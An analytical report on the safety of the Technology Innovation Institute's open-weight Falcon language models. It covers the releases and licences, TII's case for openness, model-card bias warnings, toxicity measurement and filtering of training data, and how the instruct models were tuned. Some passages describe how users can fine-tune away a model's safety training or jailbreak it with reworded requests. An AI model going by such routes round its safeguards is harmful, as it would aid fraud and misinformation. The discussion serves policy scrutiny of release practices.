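# The Technology Innovation Institute on the safety of its open-weight Falcon models

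## TII, its Falcon models and what releasing weights means

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. Since 2023 it has built a family of language models called Falcon and published the weights of successive generations. For part of 2023, a Falcon model ranked first among open models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Publishing weights creates a distinct safety problem because the developer cannot take them back. It has to address misuse mostly beforehand, through training, warnings and the licence.

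### The institute and the people who speak for it

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then the emirate's ruler, created ATRC by a law of 20 May 2020. Under the law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), ATRC answers to the Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet, which approves its strategy and budget and receives a report from it every three months. The law lists annual government appropriations first among ATRC's sources of income, followed by investment returns, grants and outside money for particular projects, but gives no amounts. It also makes ATRC responsible for the intellectual property from its research, so the decision to license a model to the whole world seems to belong to a government body and not only to a laboratory.

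Falcon is a small part of what TII does. In May 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) reported having ten research centres and more than 1,100 scientists and researchers. One centre works on AI and digital science, and others work on cryptography, directed energy, propulsion and biotechnology.

Faisal Al Bannai has been ATRC's Secretary General, the official who runs its daily business, since it began. He was already leading EDGE, Abu Dhabi's defence technology group, when he took the post, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). Three years later he was EDGE's chairman, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). By May 2024 he was also adviser to the UAE president on strategic research and advanced technology. He held the adviser and ATRC posts in October 2026.

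Below him, TII's chief executive and spokespeople have changed. Ray O. Johnson, a former chief technology officer of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin, became TII's first chief executive in 2021 and still held the post when TII announced Falcon in March 2023. Najwa Aaraj, until then chief researcher of TII's cryptography and robotics centres, succeeded him on 21 May 2024. Ebtesam Almazrouei spoke for the 2023 models. She was director of TII's AI Cross-Center Unit in May 2023 and its executive director and acting chief researcher by September. Since Falcon 3, at the end of 2024, the usual spokesman has been Hakim Hacid, chief researcher of the AI and digital science centre. He still had that title in mid-November 2026.

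### Base models, instruct models and fine-tuning

A language model's weights start out close to random. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough text, the model becomes good at continuing almost any passage, and at this stage it is called a base model. TII trained Falcon 180B, the largest of the family, on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 specialised processors.

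A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this training goal with what people want from a model in use, which is to "follow users' instructions in a helpful, harmless, and honest way". The paper deals almost entirely with the base models and leaves that second goal to later work.

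Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further in the same way on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies produces an instruct model (TII calls some of these chat models). When the data include harmful requests paired with refusals, the process is called safety tuning. Some developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

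TII made its newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, by fine-tuning Falcon-H1-Arabic, which could recognise Emirati words but did not always interpret them as the speaker meant. TII trained it further on Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about the UAE's culture and synthetic data, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported in *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

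A model's habit of refusing to help with a crime is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography, and nothing protects it from being changed. The model learned the habit through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can alter it.

TII usually calls its models "open source", which in software means that anyone can inspect and rebuild the whole program. For a language model, that would require the training data and training code as well as the weights. TII has gone part of the way, publishing 600 billion tokens from a web collection of about five trillion with the first Falcon models. "Open weights" is the narrower term, and the safety questions are about the weights.

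### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can switch the model off, fix it quickly, monitor traffic for signs of abuse, and add guardrails such as input and output filters. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

The plainest consequence of releasing weights is that the developer can't recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". If TII deleted Falcon 40B from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models, every existing copy would still work. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model after its release, TII can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch.

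The developer also can't see what people do with the model. When Reuters asked Al Bannai in May 2023 about privacy and Falcon, he replied that "we don't have access to the data going into these platforms". He offered this as reassurance, and it is a real advantage for a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building. The same lack of access prevents TII from seeing when someone uses Falcon to commit fraud.

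Özcan and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune away the safeguards inside a model with little money or effort, or get round them with cleverly worded requests, a practice known as jailbreaking. They also cite research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to catch the change. Users of many Falcon instruct models don't even need to remove the safety tuning, because TII also publishes base models that never had any.

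A licence can forbid many uses, but it deters only people who fear enforcement. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

None of this proves that a given release does harm. Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of July 2025, though they warn against taking that as evidence of safety. Still, safety work has to come early. Because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models urges them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. It is fair to hold a developer like TII to that standard, whether or not the code applies to it.

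### The releases

TII announced Falcon in March 2023 and released the weights of the 40-billion-parameter model on 25 May. In the table, "B" stands for billion parameters, and a parameter is a single weight.

| Release | Month | Sizes | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B and 7B | May 2023 (40B) | 40B, 7B | Apache 2.0; for 40B, TII Falcon LLM License 1.0 until 31 May |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180B | Falcon 180B TII License |
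| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11B | TII Terms & Conditions and Acceptable Use Policy |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7B | TII Terms & Conditions and Acceptable Use Policy |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1B, 3B, 7B, 10B | TII Terms & Conditions and Acceptable Use Policy |
| Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | Arabic: 7B; H1: 0.5B, 1.5B (two versions), 3B, 7B, 34B | Falcon-LLM License (H1) |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7B | Falcon TII License |
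| Falcon-Emirati, Falcon-ASR (speech) and Falcon-OCR-Arabic (text in images) | October 2026 | Emirati: 7B; ASR: 1.6B; OCR: no figure given | No licence named at launch |

The licence names in the table's last column are less consistent than they appear. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) first released Falcon 40B under its *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023), which included royalties for commercial use. Six days later, TII dropped the royalties and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. TII has written its own terms for most later models. For Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3, its online catalogue refers downloaders to its terms and conditions and to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The model card (the document published with a model) for *Falcon H1 7B Base* lists the licence as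 "Falcon-LLM License", while Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gave the licence of Falcon-H1R as the "Falcon TII License".

The October 2026 models are a different case. According to Al Bayan's launch report, which mentions no licence, users get access to Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat, TII's own chat platform. If people could use a model only in that way, it would stay under TII's control, and most of the losses described above would not occur.

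The table leaves out some smaller or more specialised models, including Falcon-E for devices with little computing power, Falcon Perception for images, and Falcon-H1-Tiny-R, which goes down to 0.09B. TII also released Falcon-H1-Arabic in January 2026, in sizes of 3B, 7B and 34B. Hacid was still describing the October models as his centre's latest on 13 November 2026, in Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

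### Falcon's changing rank

In the spring of 2023, Falcon 40B overtook Meta's LLaMA at the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. Falcon 180B followed in September. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) announced that it ranked first among pretrained models on the same leaderboard, and that it performed just below OpenAI's GPT-4 and on par with Google's PaLM 2 Large. Almazrouei and colleagues called it the best open model and one of the three best language models of any kind.

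The measurements support part of this. On MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, Almazrouei and colleagues report 70.6% for Falcon 180B, against 68.9% for the largest Llama 2, 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.5% for GPT-4. The lead over the best open rival was therefore small on that test, though wider on others, and "just behind" GPT-4 was generous. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, ranks the model 6th of the 23 it tracked at the time of release. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* page ranked it 213th of 248, with a score of 107 against 173 for the best model. Mistral AI's first model, with only 7 billion parameters, came out three weeks after Falcon 180B and scores 103.

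TII then stopped competing on size, and no model it has released since 2023 exceeds 34 billion parameters. Hacid explained in *Inside Falcon*, an article in the trade publication Capacity, that few people have the processors to run a very large model and that TII wanted the most capability it could get on a laptop or a robot. Capacity reports that Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 vastly outperform their bigger predecessors, although its article is based on an interview with TII's own chief researcher.

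The Falcon models are minor compared with the best open models of late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about eighty times as many as the biggest Falcon-H1, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that the leading open models trailed the closed frontier by only about four months in the first part of 2026, whereas Falcon-H1R scored 16 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists GPT-5.2 as the leader on that index, with 51.

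This matters for risk because the most serious worries about open weights, such as help with making a pathogen or automating a cyberattack, depend on how capable the model is. Someone looking for that kind of help can choose much stronger open models than Falcon. When TII opened the first weights, Reuters listed privacy violations, scams and misinformation as concerns. Those require far less capability, and a 7B model that runs on a laptop may be enough.

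## TII's public case for openness and its statements on risk

TII's leaders have defended the release of Falcon's weights many times since May 2023, in press statements, interviews and one research paper. They have given several reasons, often grouped under the word "democratisation". Some of these reasons support safety, some are unrelated to it, and at least one conflicts with it.

### The reasons TII gave

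The earliest reason given for openness was speed. In May 2023 Al Bannai told Reuters that Abu Dhabi wanted "to accelerate the use of AI". Almazrouei and colleagues developed this into a fuller argument at the end of the Falcon paper that November. They call language models a foundational technology for civilisation and conclude that developers should share them "responsibly". They argue that exchanging ideas has sped up technical and economic progress in the past, to everyone's benefit, and that publishing models would let a wider community work together to make them safer and more reliable. Of TII's statements from 2023, this one connects openness with safety most directly. But they don't explain in the closing paragraph what irresponsible sharing would be, and a technology's importance is an equally good reason for caution.

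When TII launched Falcon 180B in September 2023, Al Bannai shifted the argument for openness to who should control AI. *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development*, by Sharma, quoted him as saying that privacy and AI's impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few". Hacid made the same point in November 2024, referring to "a handful of people" instead of "a select few".

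The worry has support from outside Abu Dhabi. In an interview for the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Generative AI*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that OpenAI was lobbying hard for a licensing regime, which he thought would entrench a few mostly American companies. He also said that Falcon 40B gives answers favourable to Abu Dhabi's government, sometimes at the expense of the truth. If he is right, the release added a state to the few who decide how chatbots describe the world. Anyone can retrain Falcon to remove the slant, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT, but many users will use the model unchanged.

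A third reason, national independence, became prominent in February 2024, when TII set up the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit for open generative AI, and pledged US$300 million to its projects. The Technology Innovation Institute (2024) argued that the foundation would reduce dependence on outside vendors and let organisations make their own technical choices. That September, Al Bannai said in TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024) that countries need a compelling open alternative to the "proprietary AI from the large players". By then, Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals to use the UAE's models.

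This is probably the strongest of TII's reasons, because a ministry that holds the weights can keep using Falcon whatever TII, or any American company, later decides. It is also the reason that conflicts most plainly with safety, because TII can't switch off a fraudster's copy either.

Reputation may have mattered more than any of this at the start. Perrigo (2024) reported in TIME magazine that the model had cost several million dollars to train, and that Al Bannai expected the boost to the UAE's standing to be enough of a return for the government. Before Falcon, Al Bannai told him, "we were not on the map". TIME later gave attracting talent as a further aim. The plan seems to have worked. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Perrigo that people learned almost overnight that the UAE could train models. Reputation is a legitimate aim, but a reputation won on a leaderboard comes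 within days of release and depends on the model being strong, so a developer seeking one has little reason to hold back a strong model for more testing.

Hacid made the broadest claim some time after TII released Falcon Arabic in May 2025. He said in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* that everyone should have AI as a right, and that it should not be "a privilege of only a few". In the same interview he called open source a "strategic differentiator" for Falcon. The two descriptions are in some tension, because a company can drop a differentiator once it stops working, but a right would still hold.

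### Misuse at the launches of 2023

One reason Google and OpenAI had given for keeping their models closed was that people could manipulate them to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. Warner presented this reason alongside TII's case for openness in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* in May 2023, and Sharma did the same in September.

TII's officials did not directly address the risks of open release on either occasion. In May, Al Bannai called the release a milestone in "fostering AI innovation" and looked forward to the uses that researchers and entrepreneurs would find. Almazrouei said that publishing the weights promotes transparency and accountability. She presumably meant TII's accountability for the model, which outsiders could now inspect. Users become less accountable, since nobody monitors what they do. Al Bannai came closest to conceding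 a difficulty in September, when he said that TII "may not have all the answers", without specifying which were missing, but would keep collaborating with the open-source community so that everyone shared in the benefits.

TII left the worry about misuse unanswered at both launches. It deserves some allowance for this, because newspapers cut quotations and neither article shows that the reporter asked Al Bannai about it. Reuters did ask him about the privacy risk, but his reply, that TII can't see the data in users' own copies, doesn't address misinformation.

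Risk came up again in November 2024, when TII held a two-day summit on open-source AI in Abu Dhabi. *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* (Combs, 2024) noted that advocates of closed models point to security vulnerabilities and a lack of quality assurance. In TII's announcement of the summit, Hacid had called open-source AI "far from simple" and listed unsettled questions about control, policy, computing power and hardware. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, discussed the drawbacks of open models but argued that the benefits outweigh the risks in the long term. Afterwards Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, told the Abu Dhabi Media Office that the summit had fostered collaboration with "equity and safety at its core".

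Neither TII nor the Media Office reported any safety commitments or findings from the two days. They named institutions including Meta, Google DeepMind, Cerebras, Oxford and Tsinghua University, but no organisation devoted to AI safety.

### Hacid's later claims about safety

Hacid was more definite with Rest of World, saying that TII was training its models on human feedback and removing harmful content. Any evidence of this should be in the model documentation. He also said that TII was "actively working with international AI safety organizations" to bring Falcon into line with best practice and was building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse. He added that TII reserved the right to change its terms if safety problems appeared.

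Hacid named no organisation. The nearest thing to a named partner is the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, an international group concerned with AI safety and security, which Combs reported the UAE had joined. But the state's membership doesn't show who has examined a Falcon model. A partnership of the kind Hacid described would normally produce some record, such as a joint evaluation or a list of faults found and fixed, and he pointed to none.

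The observation tools are harder to understand. TII can monitor use of Falcon Chat, count downloads, and inspect the modified versions people post publicly on Hugging Face. It can't observe a copy running on a private machine unless the copy comes with software that reports back, and a user who wanted to hide could run the weights without that software. Such reporting would also undo the privacy that Al Bannai offered in 2023 as a reason to trust Falcon. Hacid may have had only the hosted service in mind, in which case the tools don't address the problem specific to open weights.

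New terms can apply to later downloads, but how they affect people who already have a copy depends on the wording of TII's policy.

Ray Johnson, TII's first chief executive, said in Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". He gave no example of what made the research safe. The article calls him chief executive, a post he left in May 2024, so the remark may be older than the article.

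Hacid explained the principle behind these claims in an undated interview with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*. "In practice, transparency often strengthens safety", he said, because people all over the world can test, criticise and improve a published model. He added that responsible release practices and clear accountability will matter more than secrecy.

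Critics of careless releases would agree with much of that. Özcan and colleagues also reject a plain choice between open and closed, and propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They complain that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Hacid and Al Bannai did not say in any of these interviews what test result would lead TII to keep a Falcon model closed.

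### Whether openness makes a model safer

Hacid's principle has some merit. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, examine its internal calculations, and compare the base model with the instruct model. None of this is possible through a chat window, but simpler scrutiny doesn't require the weights. Anyone could have noticed the political slant that Narayanan described by asking a hosted chatbot questions.

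The principle comes from software, where Linux, the free operating system, is the standard success story. In TFiR's *UAE is building an open source GenAI model called Falcon*, Hacid credited Linux with empowering developers, and Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* presented the Falcon Foundation as an attempt to create a global standard in the same way. Hacid acknowledged that open-source AI is more complicated than ordinary software. One complication seems decisive for misuse. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, its users are the ones in danger, so they want the fix and install it.

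A hospital whose copy of Falcon gives biased advice likewise has a reason to install a corrected version. Someone who uses Falcon to write scam messages has no reason to install a version that refuses, and TII can neither replace his copy nor see that he has one. Publishing a fault may even help him, because a description of how to get around a model's refusals also shows him how to do it. Openness can therefore improve a model for well-meaning users while doing very little to stop deliberate misuse.

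A defender of TII could give a better reply than Hacid did by arguing that a release should be judged by how much harm it adds to what people could do anyway. For a small model in 2026, that is probably very little, since a scammer who couldn't get Falcon-H1 would download something else. Özcan and colleagues give this argument some support. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against applying a single rule to models with such different capabilities and risks.

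The reply doesn't apply to everything TII has released. In September 2023 TII presented Falcon 180B as the best open model in the world, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that releasing it made no difference. TII also didn't choose small models to limit risk. A year later Al Bannai told TIME he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the advantage Hacid saw in small models was that more people could run them.

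Arabic is a further exception. Rest of World reported that TII's Arabic models fill a gap that Western developers have mostly overlooked. Someone who wants to write convincing fraudulent messages in Arabic may then have fewer other models to choose from, and a good open-weight Arabic model would add more risk than another English one of the same size.

### Who can use the models, and what stays closed

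A free download is only useful to people with the hardware to run it. Falcon 180B needs about 400GB of memory. Its 180 billion parameters alone take up 360GB in the usual format, at two bytes each. A top AI processor of 2023 typically held 80GB, so a user needed at least five. Compressing each parameter to half a byte loses some accuracy and still leaves 90GB, more than one such processor could hold. A large company or a well-funded university could manage this, but they are a much smaller group than the "everyone" in TII's statements.

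Hacid told Combs that open source matters so much because "without compute you don't have AI". He is half right, since downloading a model spares people the cost of training it, but they still have to pay to run it. In 2023 ATRC's commercial arm, VentureOne, promised free computing power to the most innovative proposals for using Falcon 40B, Warner reported. TII also intended the Falcon Foundation to provide open computing resources. TII announced no timetable for spending the US$300 million.

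The smaller models did much more for access. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech*, Falcon 2 could run on a single graphics processor. Capacity reported that some laptops can run Falcon 3 with no internet connection. By the same arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14GB. This helps students and small clinics, but running a model offline on a laptop also removes a check on misuse. Most users of a 180B model would have to rent space in a data centre, whose owner can cut off a customer who breaks the law.

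Being able to run a model is also different from having a say in how it develops. Al Bannai has been candid about the limits on sharing. In Thomas's October 2024 profile, *Man on a Mission*, he repeated that AI "should not be controlled by the few" and then described a business plan in which everyone collaborates on the base model and each developer builds its own specialised version, such as one for medicine or law, that "will be a proprietary solution". VentureOne had already launched a company, AI71, to do this. Its products include a healthcare system and a call-centre agent.

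Al Bannai told TIME that the UAE has an advantage in its willingness to use private data, such as hospital records, to train future proprietary models for governments and businesses. "The real jewel is in the private data", he said. Zhang (2024), in a critical opinion piece, attributes a similar advantage to authoritarian government, which lets AI companies train on vast amounts of personal data. Software companies commonly give away a base product and sell what they build on it. Here, however, that arrangement leaves the most valuable parts with a state council and its companies, which is hard to reconcile with Al Bannai's case against control by the few.

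Hacid has set a stricter standard than TII has met. He told TFiR that open-source AI needs to go beyond sharing weights and open up the training code, the data and other parts of the process. TII has published roughly an eighth of Falcon's original web collection, so people who download Falcon don't have the "access to the whole system" that Hacid told Combs open source gives users. Without the rest of the data, a researcher who finds that Falcon 40B favours Abu Dhabi's government can't easily tell whether the slant came from the web or from somebody's choice about what to include.

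The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has since come closer to Hacid's standard with K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters that it released under Apache 2.0 in September 2026. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists the pre-training data, code, training logs and intermediate versions as part of the release. The data came later than the weights, and KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) reports that the public could not yet download the main training datasets the day after the launch.

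## Bias warnings and safety training in the model documentation

TII's officials said little about risk when they launched the first Falcon models, but in the model cards TII told users to expect bias from the models and to assess the risks before deploying them. TII also listed the data it had used to turn its base models into instruct models, which gives a fair idea of how much safety training the 2023 models received.

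### The warnings of 2023

TII used almost the same wording in the model cards for its three base models, *Falcon-7B*, *Falcon-40B* and *Falcon-180B*. It warned that because each model learned from text representative of the web, "it will carry the stereotypes and biases commonly encountered online". It declared production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" out of scope, along with any irresponsible or harmful use. It advised developers to fine-tune a model for their own task and add guardrails before production.

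TII did not define "irresponsible" or "harmful" in the model cards, so the words give developers little guidance. For Falcon 180B, it did add a reference to its acceptable use policy.

TII's warnings about language are more specific. It listed English, German, Spanish and French as the main languages of Falcon 40B and 180B, its flagship models of 2023, and said the models had limited ability in seven other European languages. It warned that they would not work properly in any other language. That excludes Arabic, the official language of the United Arab Emirates, where TII is based.

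The 7B card contradicts itself on languages. TII listed the same eleven near the top but warned further down that the model had learned from English and French only. The breakdown of the training data supports the warning, since French is the only language besides English with its own web data, at 3% of the tokens. A developer who relied on the list could have chosen the model for a Spanish helpline, to which it was poorly suited.

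TII probably copied the list from a larger model's card. It also seems to have copied the training token counts for Falcon 180B from Falcon 40B. The two sets of counts are identical and add up to 1,000 billion, but Falcon 180B trained on 3,500 billion. The warnings about bias and production use also appear, in nearly the same words, in the card for an earlier set of small research models. They are best read as general statements about any model trained on web data. That doesn't make them less true, but a user can't tell from them which stereotypes to expect or whether the 180B model is worse than the 7B. For test results, TII referred readers to Hugging Face's leaderboard, which mainly ranks ability.

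The instruct models came with the same warnings about bias and production use. In its cards for *falcon-7b-instruct*, *Falcon-40B-Instruct* and *Falcon-180B-Chat*, TII advised users to develop their own guardrails. Yet it opened all three cards by recommending the model to anyone who wants a "ready-to-use chat/instruct model", so a developer in a hurry could easily adopt the model without noticing the advice about guardrails.

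None of the six cards mentions the slant towards Abu Dhabi's government that Narayanan described in Falcon 40B. TII blamed the web for its models' biases, but an English-language crawl full of blogs and news sites is not an obvious source of this one.

### The warnings of January 2026

*Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), the launch article for TII's Arabic models, says that they "may reflect biases from training data". TII had earlier written "will" instead of "may" and had also mentioned "stereotypes". It reported no measurement of bias in the article that would justify the milder claim.

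TII kept the advice to add guardrails and to evaluate the model for each task. It added warnings that the models can make up information, that they may perform worse on extremely long inputs, and that nobody should rely on them alone for medical, legal or financial decisions.

The warning about professional decisions is sensible, but it is in tension with the rest of the article. TII presented the 34B version as designed for "high-stakes domains", including legal analysis and medical summarisation, and promoted its ability to take in hundreds of pages at once. A lawyer or doctor could heed the warning by checking every answer, but checking a summary properly means reading most of those pages, which people use such a model largely to avoid.

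The article contains no warnings against harmful uses or about weaker languages. These omissions matter less than they would in a model card, because a launch article is partly an advertisement and TII can set out restrictions elsewhere. The models still had language limits, however. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* page lists English, French, Spanish and Portuguese as the supported languages for Falcon 3's 7B instruct model. The 34B Arabic model scored close to 80% on ArabCulture, a test of cultural knowledge, but only about 53% on AraDice, which covers Arabic dialects and on which the 7B version scored slightly higher. TII published these scores without mentioning dialects among the limitations.

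### What the toxicity score measured

Only one measurement related to bias supports the 2023 warnings, and TII made it on training data, not on a model. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe how they built RefinedWeb, the collection of web pages that supplied most of Falcon's training text. They scored its documents with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates how toxic a text is, and compared the results with those for The Pile. The Pile was a popular public dataset in which web pages make up only 18% of the text and the rest comes from chosen sources such as books and technical papers.

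Penedo and colleagues plotted a curve for each dataset showing the proportion of documents that scored below each possible toxicity score. If RefinedWeb were much more toxic than The Pile, its curve would be visibly lower, because fewer of its documents would have low scores. The curves were similar, and they concluded that RefinedWeb is "about as toxic as The Pile". They called this a basic analysis and encouraged others to further analyze the part of the data that TII had published.

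Many researchers expected raw web text to contain more abusive material than a curated dataset, but the two scored similarly on this measure. A similar score doesn't mean that either dataset is free of abusive material. RefinedWeb holds about 10 billion documents, so if one in a thousand were abusive, it would contain ten million abusive documents.

The toxicity analysis of RefinedWeb also covers only part of Falcon's training data, leaving out Reddit threads, books and pages in European languages other than English. Penedo and colleagues blocked reddit.com, Wikipedia and other popular sources from RefinedWeb because they expected developers to add those separately. The *Falcon-40B* card lists conversations from Reddit and two technical forums as 5% of the training tokens, and English RefinedWeb as 75%.

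A larger problem is that Perspective defines toxicity as "content that is rude or disrespectful". A tool that looks for rudeness would probably give a low score to the sentence "Women make wonderful nurses because they are caring by nature, and it would be unkind to burden them with surgery", because it contains no insult and even pays a compliment. The same tool might give a high score to a furious but harmless complaint about a late train. A model trained on many such sentences about women could favour men when asked to rank applicants for surgical training, without producing a rude word.

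Text can also be dangerous without being rude, such as instructions for making a poison. Penedo and colleagues acknowledged that the definition doesn't cover social biases or harmfulness, and Almazrouei and colleagues repeated this in the model card at the end of the Falcon paper. TII warned users most firmly about stereotypes, although it had not measured them. It had measured rudeness but did not mention it in its six model cards on Hugging Face.

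### How TII filtered the web

Before scoring anything, Penedo and colleagues removed adult and fraudulent sites using two checks based only on each page's web address.

For the first check, they took a public blocklist of about 4.6 million domains, originally meant for universities. They tried it on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They then inspected by hand every address that had matched more than 4,000 times and removed harmless ones from the list, such as blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites.

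The other check scored the words in a web address. Some words led to a block even inside a longer string, while others had to appear as whole words. Milder ones, such as "sex" or "webcam", led to a block only if at least two appeared together, which spared most medical and legal pages.

Earlier research had found good reason not to filter the text with lists of banned words or automated classifiers. It showed that the lists remove legal and medical writing, and that the classifiers remove too much writing by and about minorities. A filter meant to reduce prejudice can therefore make it worse by deleting writing by and about the people that prejudice targets. Penedo and colleagues relied on simple rules wherever they could, an approach they called "neutral filtering".

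The filter does almost nothing to remove prejudiced text. The blocklist has about 4.5 million domains in its adult category and 390 in its category for hate and racism. A racist essay on an ordinary blog would pass both checks, and Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr are among the largest sources in RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues wrote in its datasheet that the collection probably contains offensive material. They also answered "No" to the question of whether anyone had conducted an ethical review.

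By 2026 TII had replaced simple rules, at least for Falcon-H1-Arabic, with what it called deep linguistic analysis, which keeps coherent, well-structured text and discards noise. This selects for good writing, so a well-written stereotype passes easily. It may also favour formal Arabic over the dialects, which people often write casually, although TII added many more dialect sources to compensate. Hacid told Rest of World that TII was removing harmful content, but the article describes only the removal of noise.

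### How TII tuned the 2023 instruct models

The table shows what TII reported in the three instruct cards of 2023 and in the Falcon-H1-Arabic article. "Red-teaming" means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Preference training | Refusal data, red-teaming or safety scores |
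|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 250 million tokens: Baize 65%, GPT4All 25%, GPTeacher 5%, RefinedWeb 5% | None reported | None reported |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 150 million tokens from Baize, mixed with 5% RefinedWeb | None reported | None reported |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | Ultrachat, Platypus and Airoboros; no amounts given | None reported | None reported |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | Arabic instructions, long-context examples and reasoning tasks; no amounts given | DPO | None reported |

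The amounts of fine-tuning data for 2023 are small. The 7B model's original training used about 6,000 times as much text as its fine-tuning. A small dataset can still change a model's manner a great deal, so the size alone doesn't show that the tuning failed. It is consistent, though, with the limitations section of the Falcon paper, where Almazrouei and colleagues call these models "lightly tuned" versions that TII released to demonstrate what was possible. They strongly recommend that anyone deploying Falcon add guardrails and test for bias and harm in their particular use. They also suggest that RLHF may make the models "more robust to adversarial queries", meaning requests worded to trick a model into a harmful answer.

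The advice was sound, but TII gave it in November 2023, when all three instruct models were already public. TII had identified a kind of training that might make its chatbots harder to misuse, but left it to later work or to its users.

TII may have done safety work that it didn't report, and how likely that is depends on the kind of work. TII is very unlikely to have used RLHF on the 2023 models, because Almazrouei and colleagues discuss it only as something that might help. It also probably didn't fine-tune the 7B model on a separate set of refusals, because the four sources listed in the model's card add up to 100% of the fine-tuning data.

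The named datasets could still contain refusals. Baize, the main source for both smaller models, consists of conversations in which a chatbot wrote both sides. If that chatbot declined some requests, Falcon may have learned to decline similar ones without anyone at TII intending it. The card for *Falcon-180B-Chat* doesn't state what share of the training data came from each of its three datasets, so readers can rule out less about that model's training.

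Red-teaming is the hardest to judge. The Falcon paper credits Penedo with human evaluation during fine-tuning, but none of the instruct cards mentions any. TII evidently did some work that it left out of the cards, and its staff may have tried harmful requests informally. If they did, users never got the results, so developers could not use them when deciding whether to build on the model.

Hugging Face displays one test result beside *falcon-7b-instruct*, a score of 2.47 on GPQA, which is a set of difficult science questions. The score does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests or treats people fairly.

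Better safety tuning would have reached only some of Falcon's users. TII advised developers in all three instruct model cards to build their own chatbots from the base model, because an instruct model may not be ideal for further fine-tuning. This is reasonable engineering advice, but developers who follow it lose whatever refusals the instruct model had and must add their own. The base model also seems to be much more popular. Hugging Face's pages show about 372,000 downloads in a month for Falcon-7B and about 27,000 for its instruct version. One user can download a model many times, but repeat downloads alone probably don't explain a gap of nearly fourteen to one.

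### Hacid's claim about Falcon 3

For Falcon 3, TII greatly expanded the training done after the base model is built, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Capacity quoted Hacid as saying that this "boosted performance" and paraphrased him as saying that it also improved the model's safety. The article includes no test or figure for the improvement and no description of the added examples.

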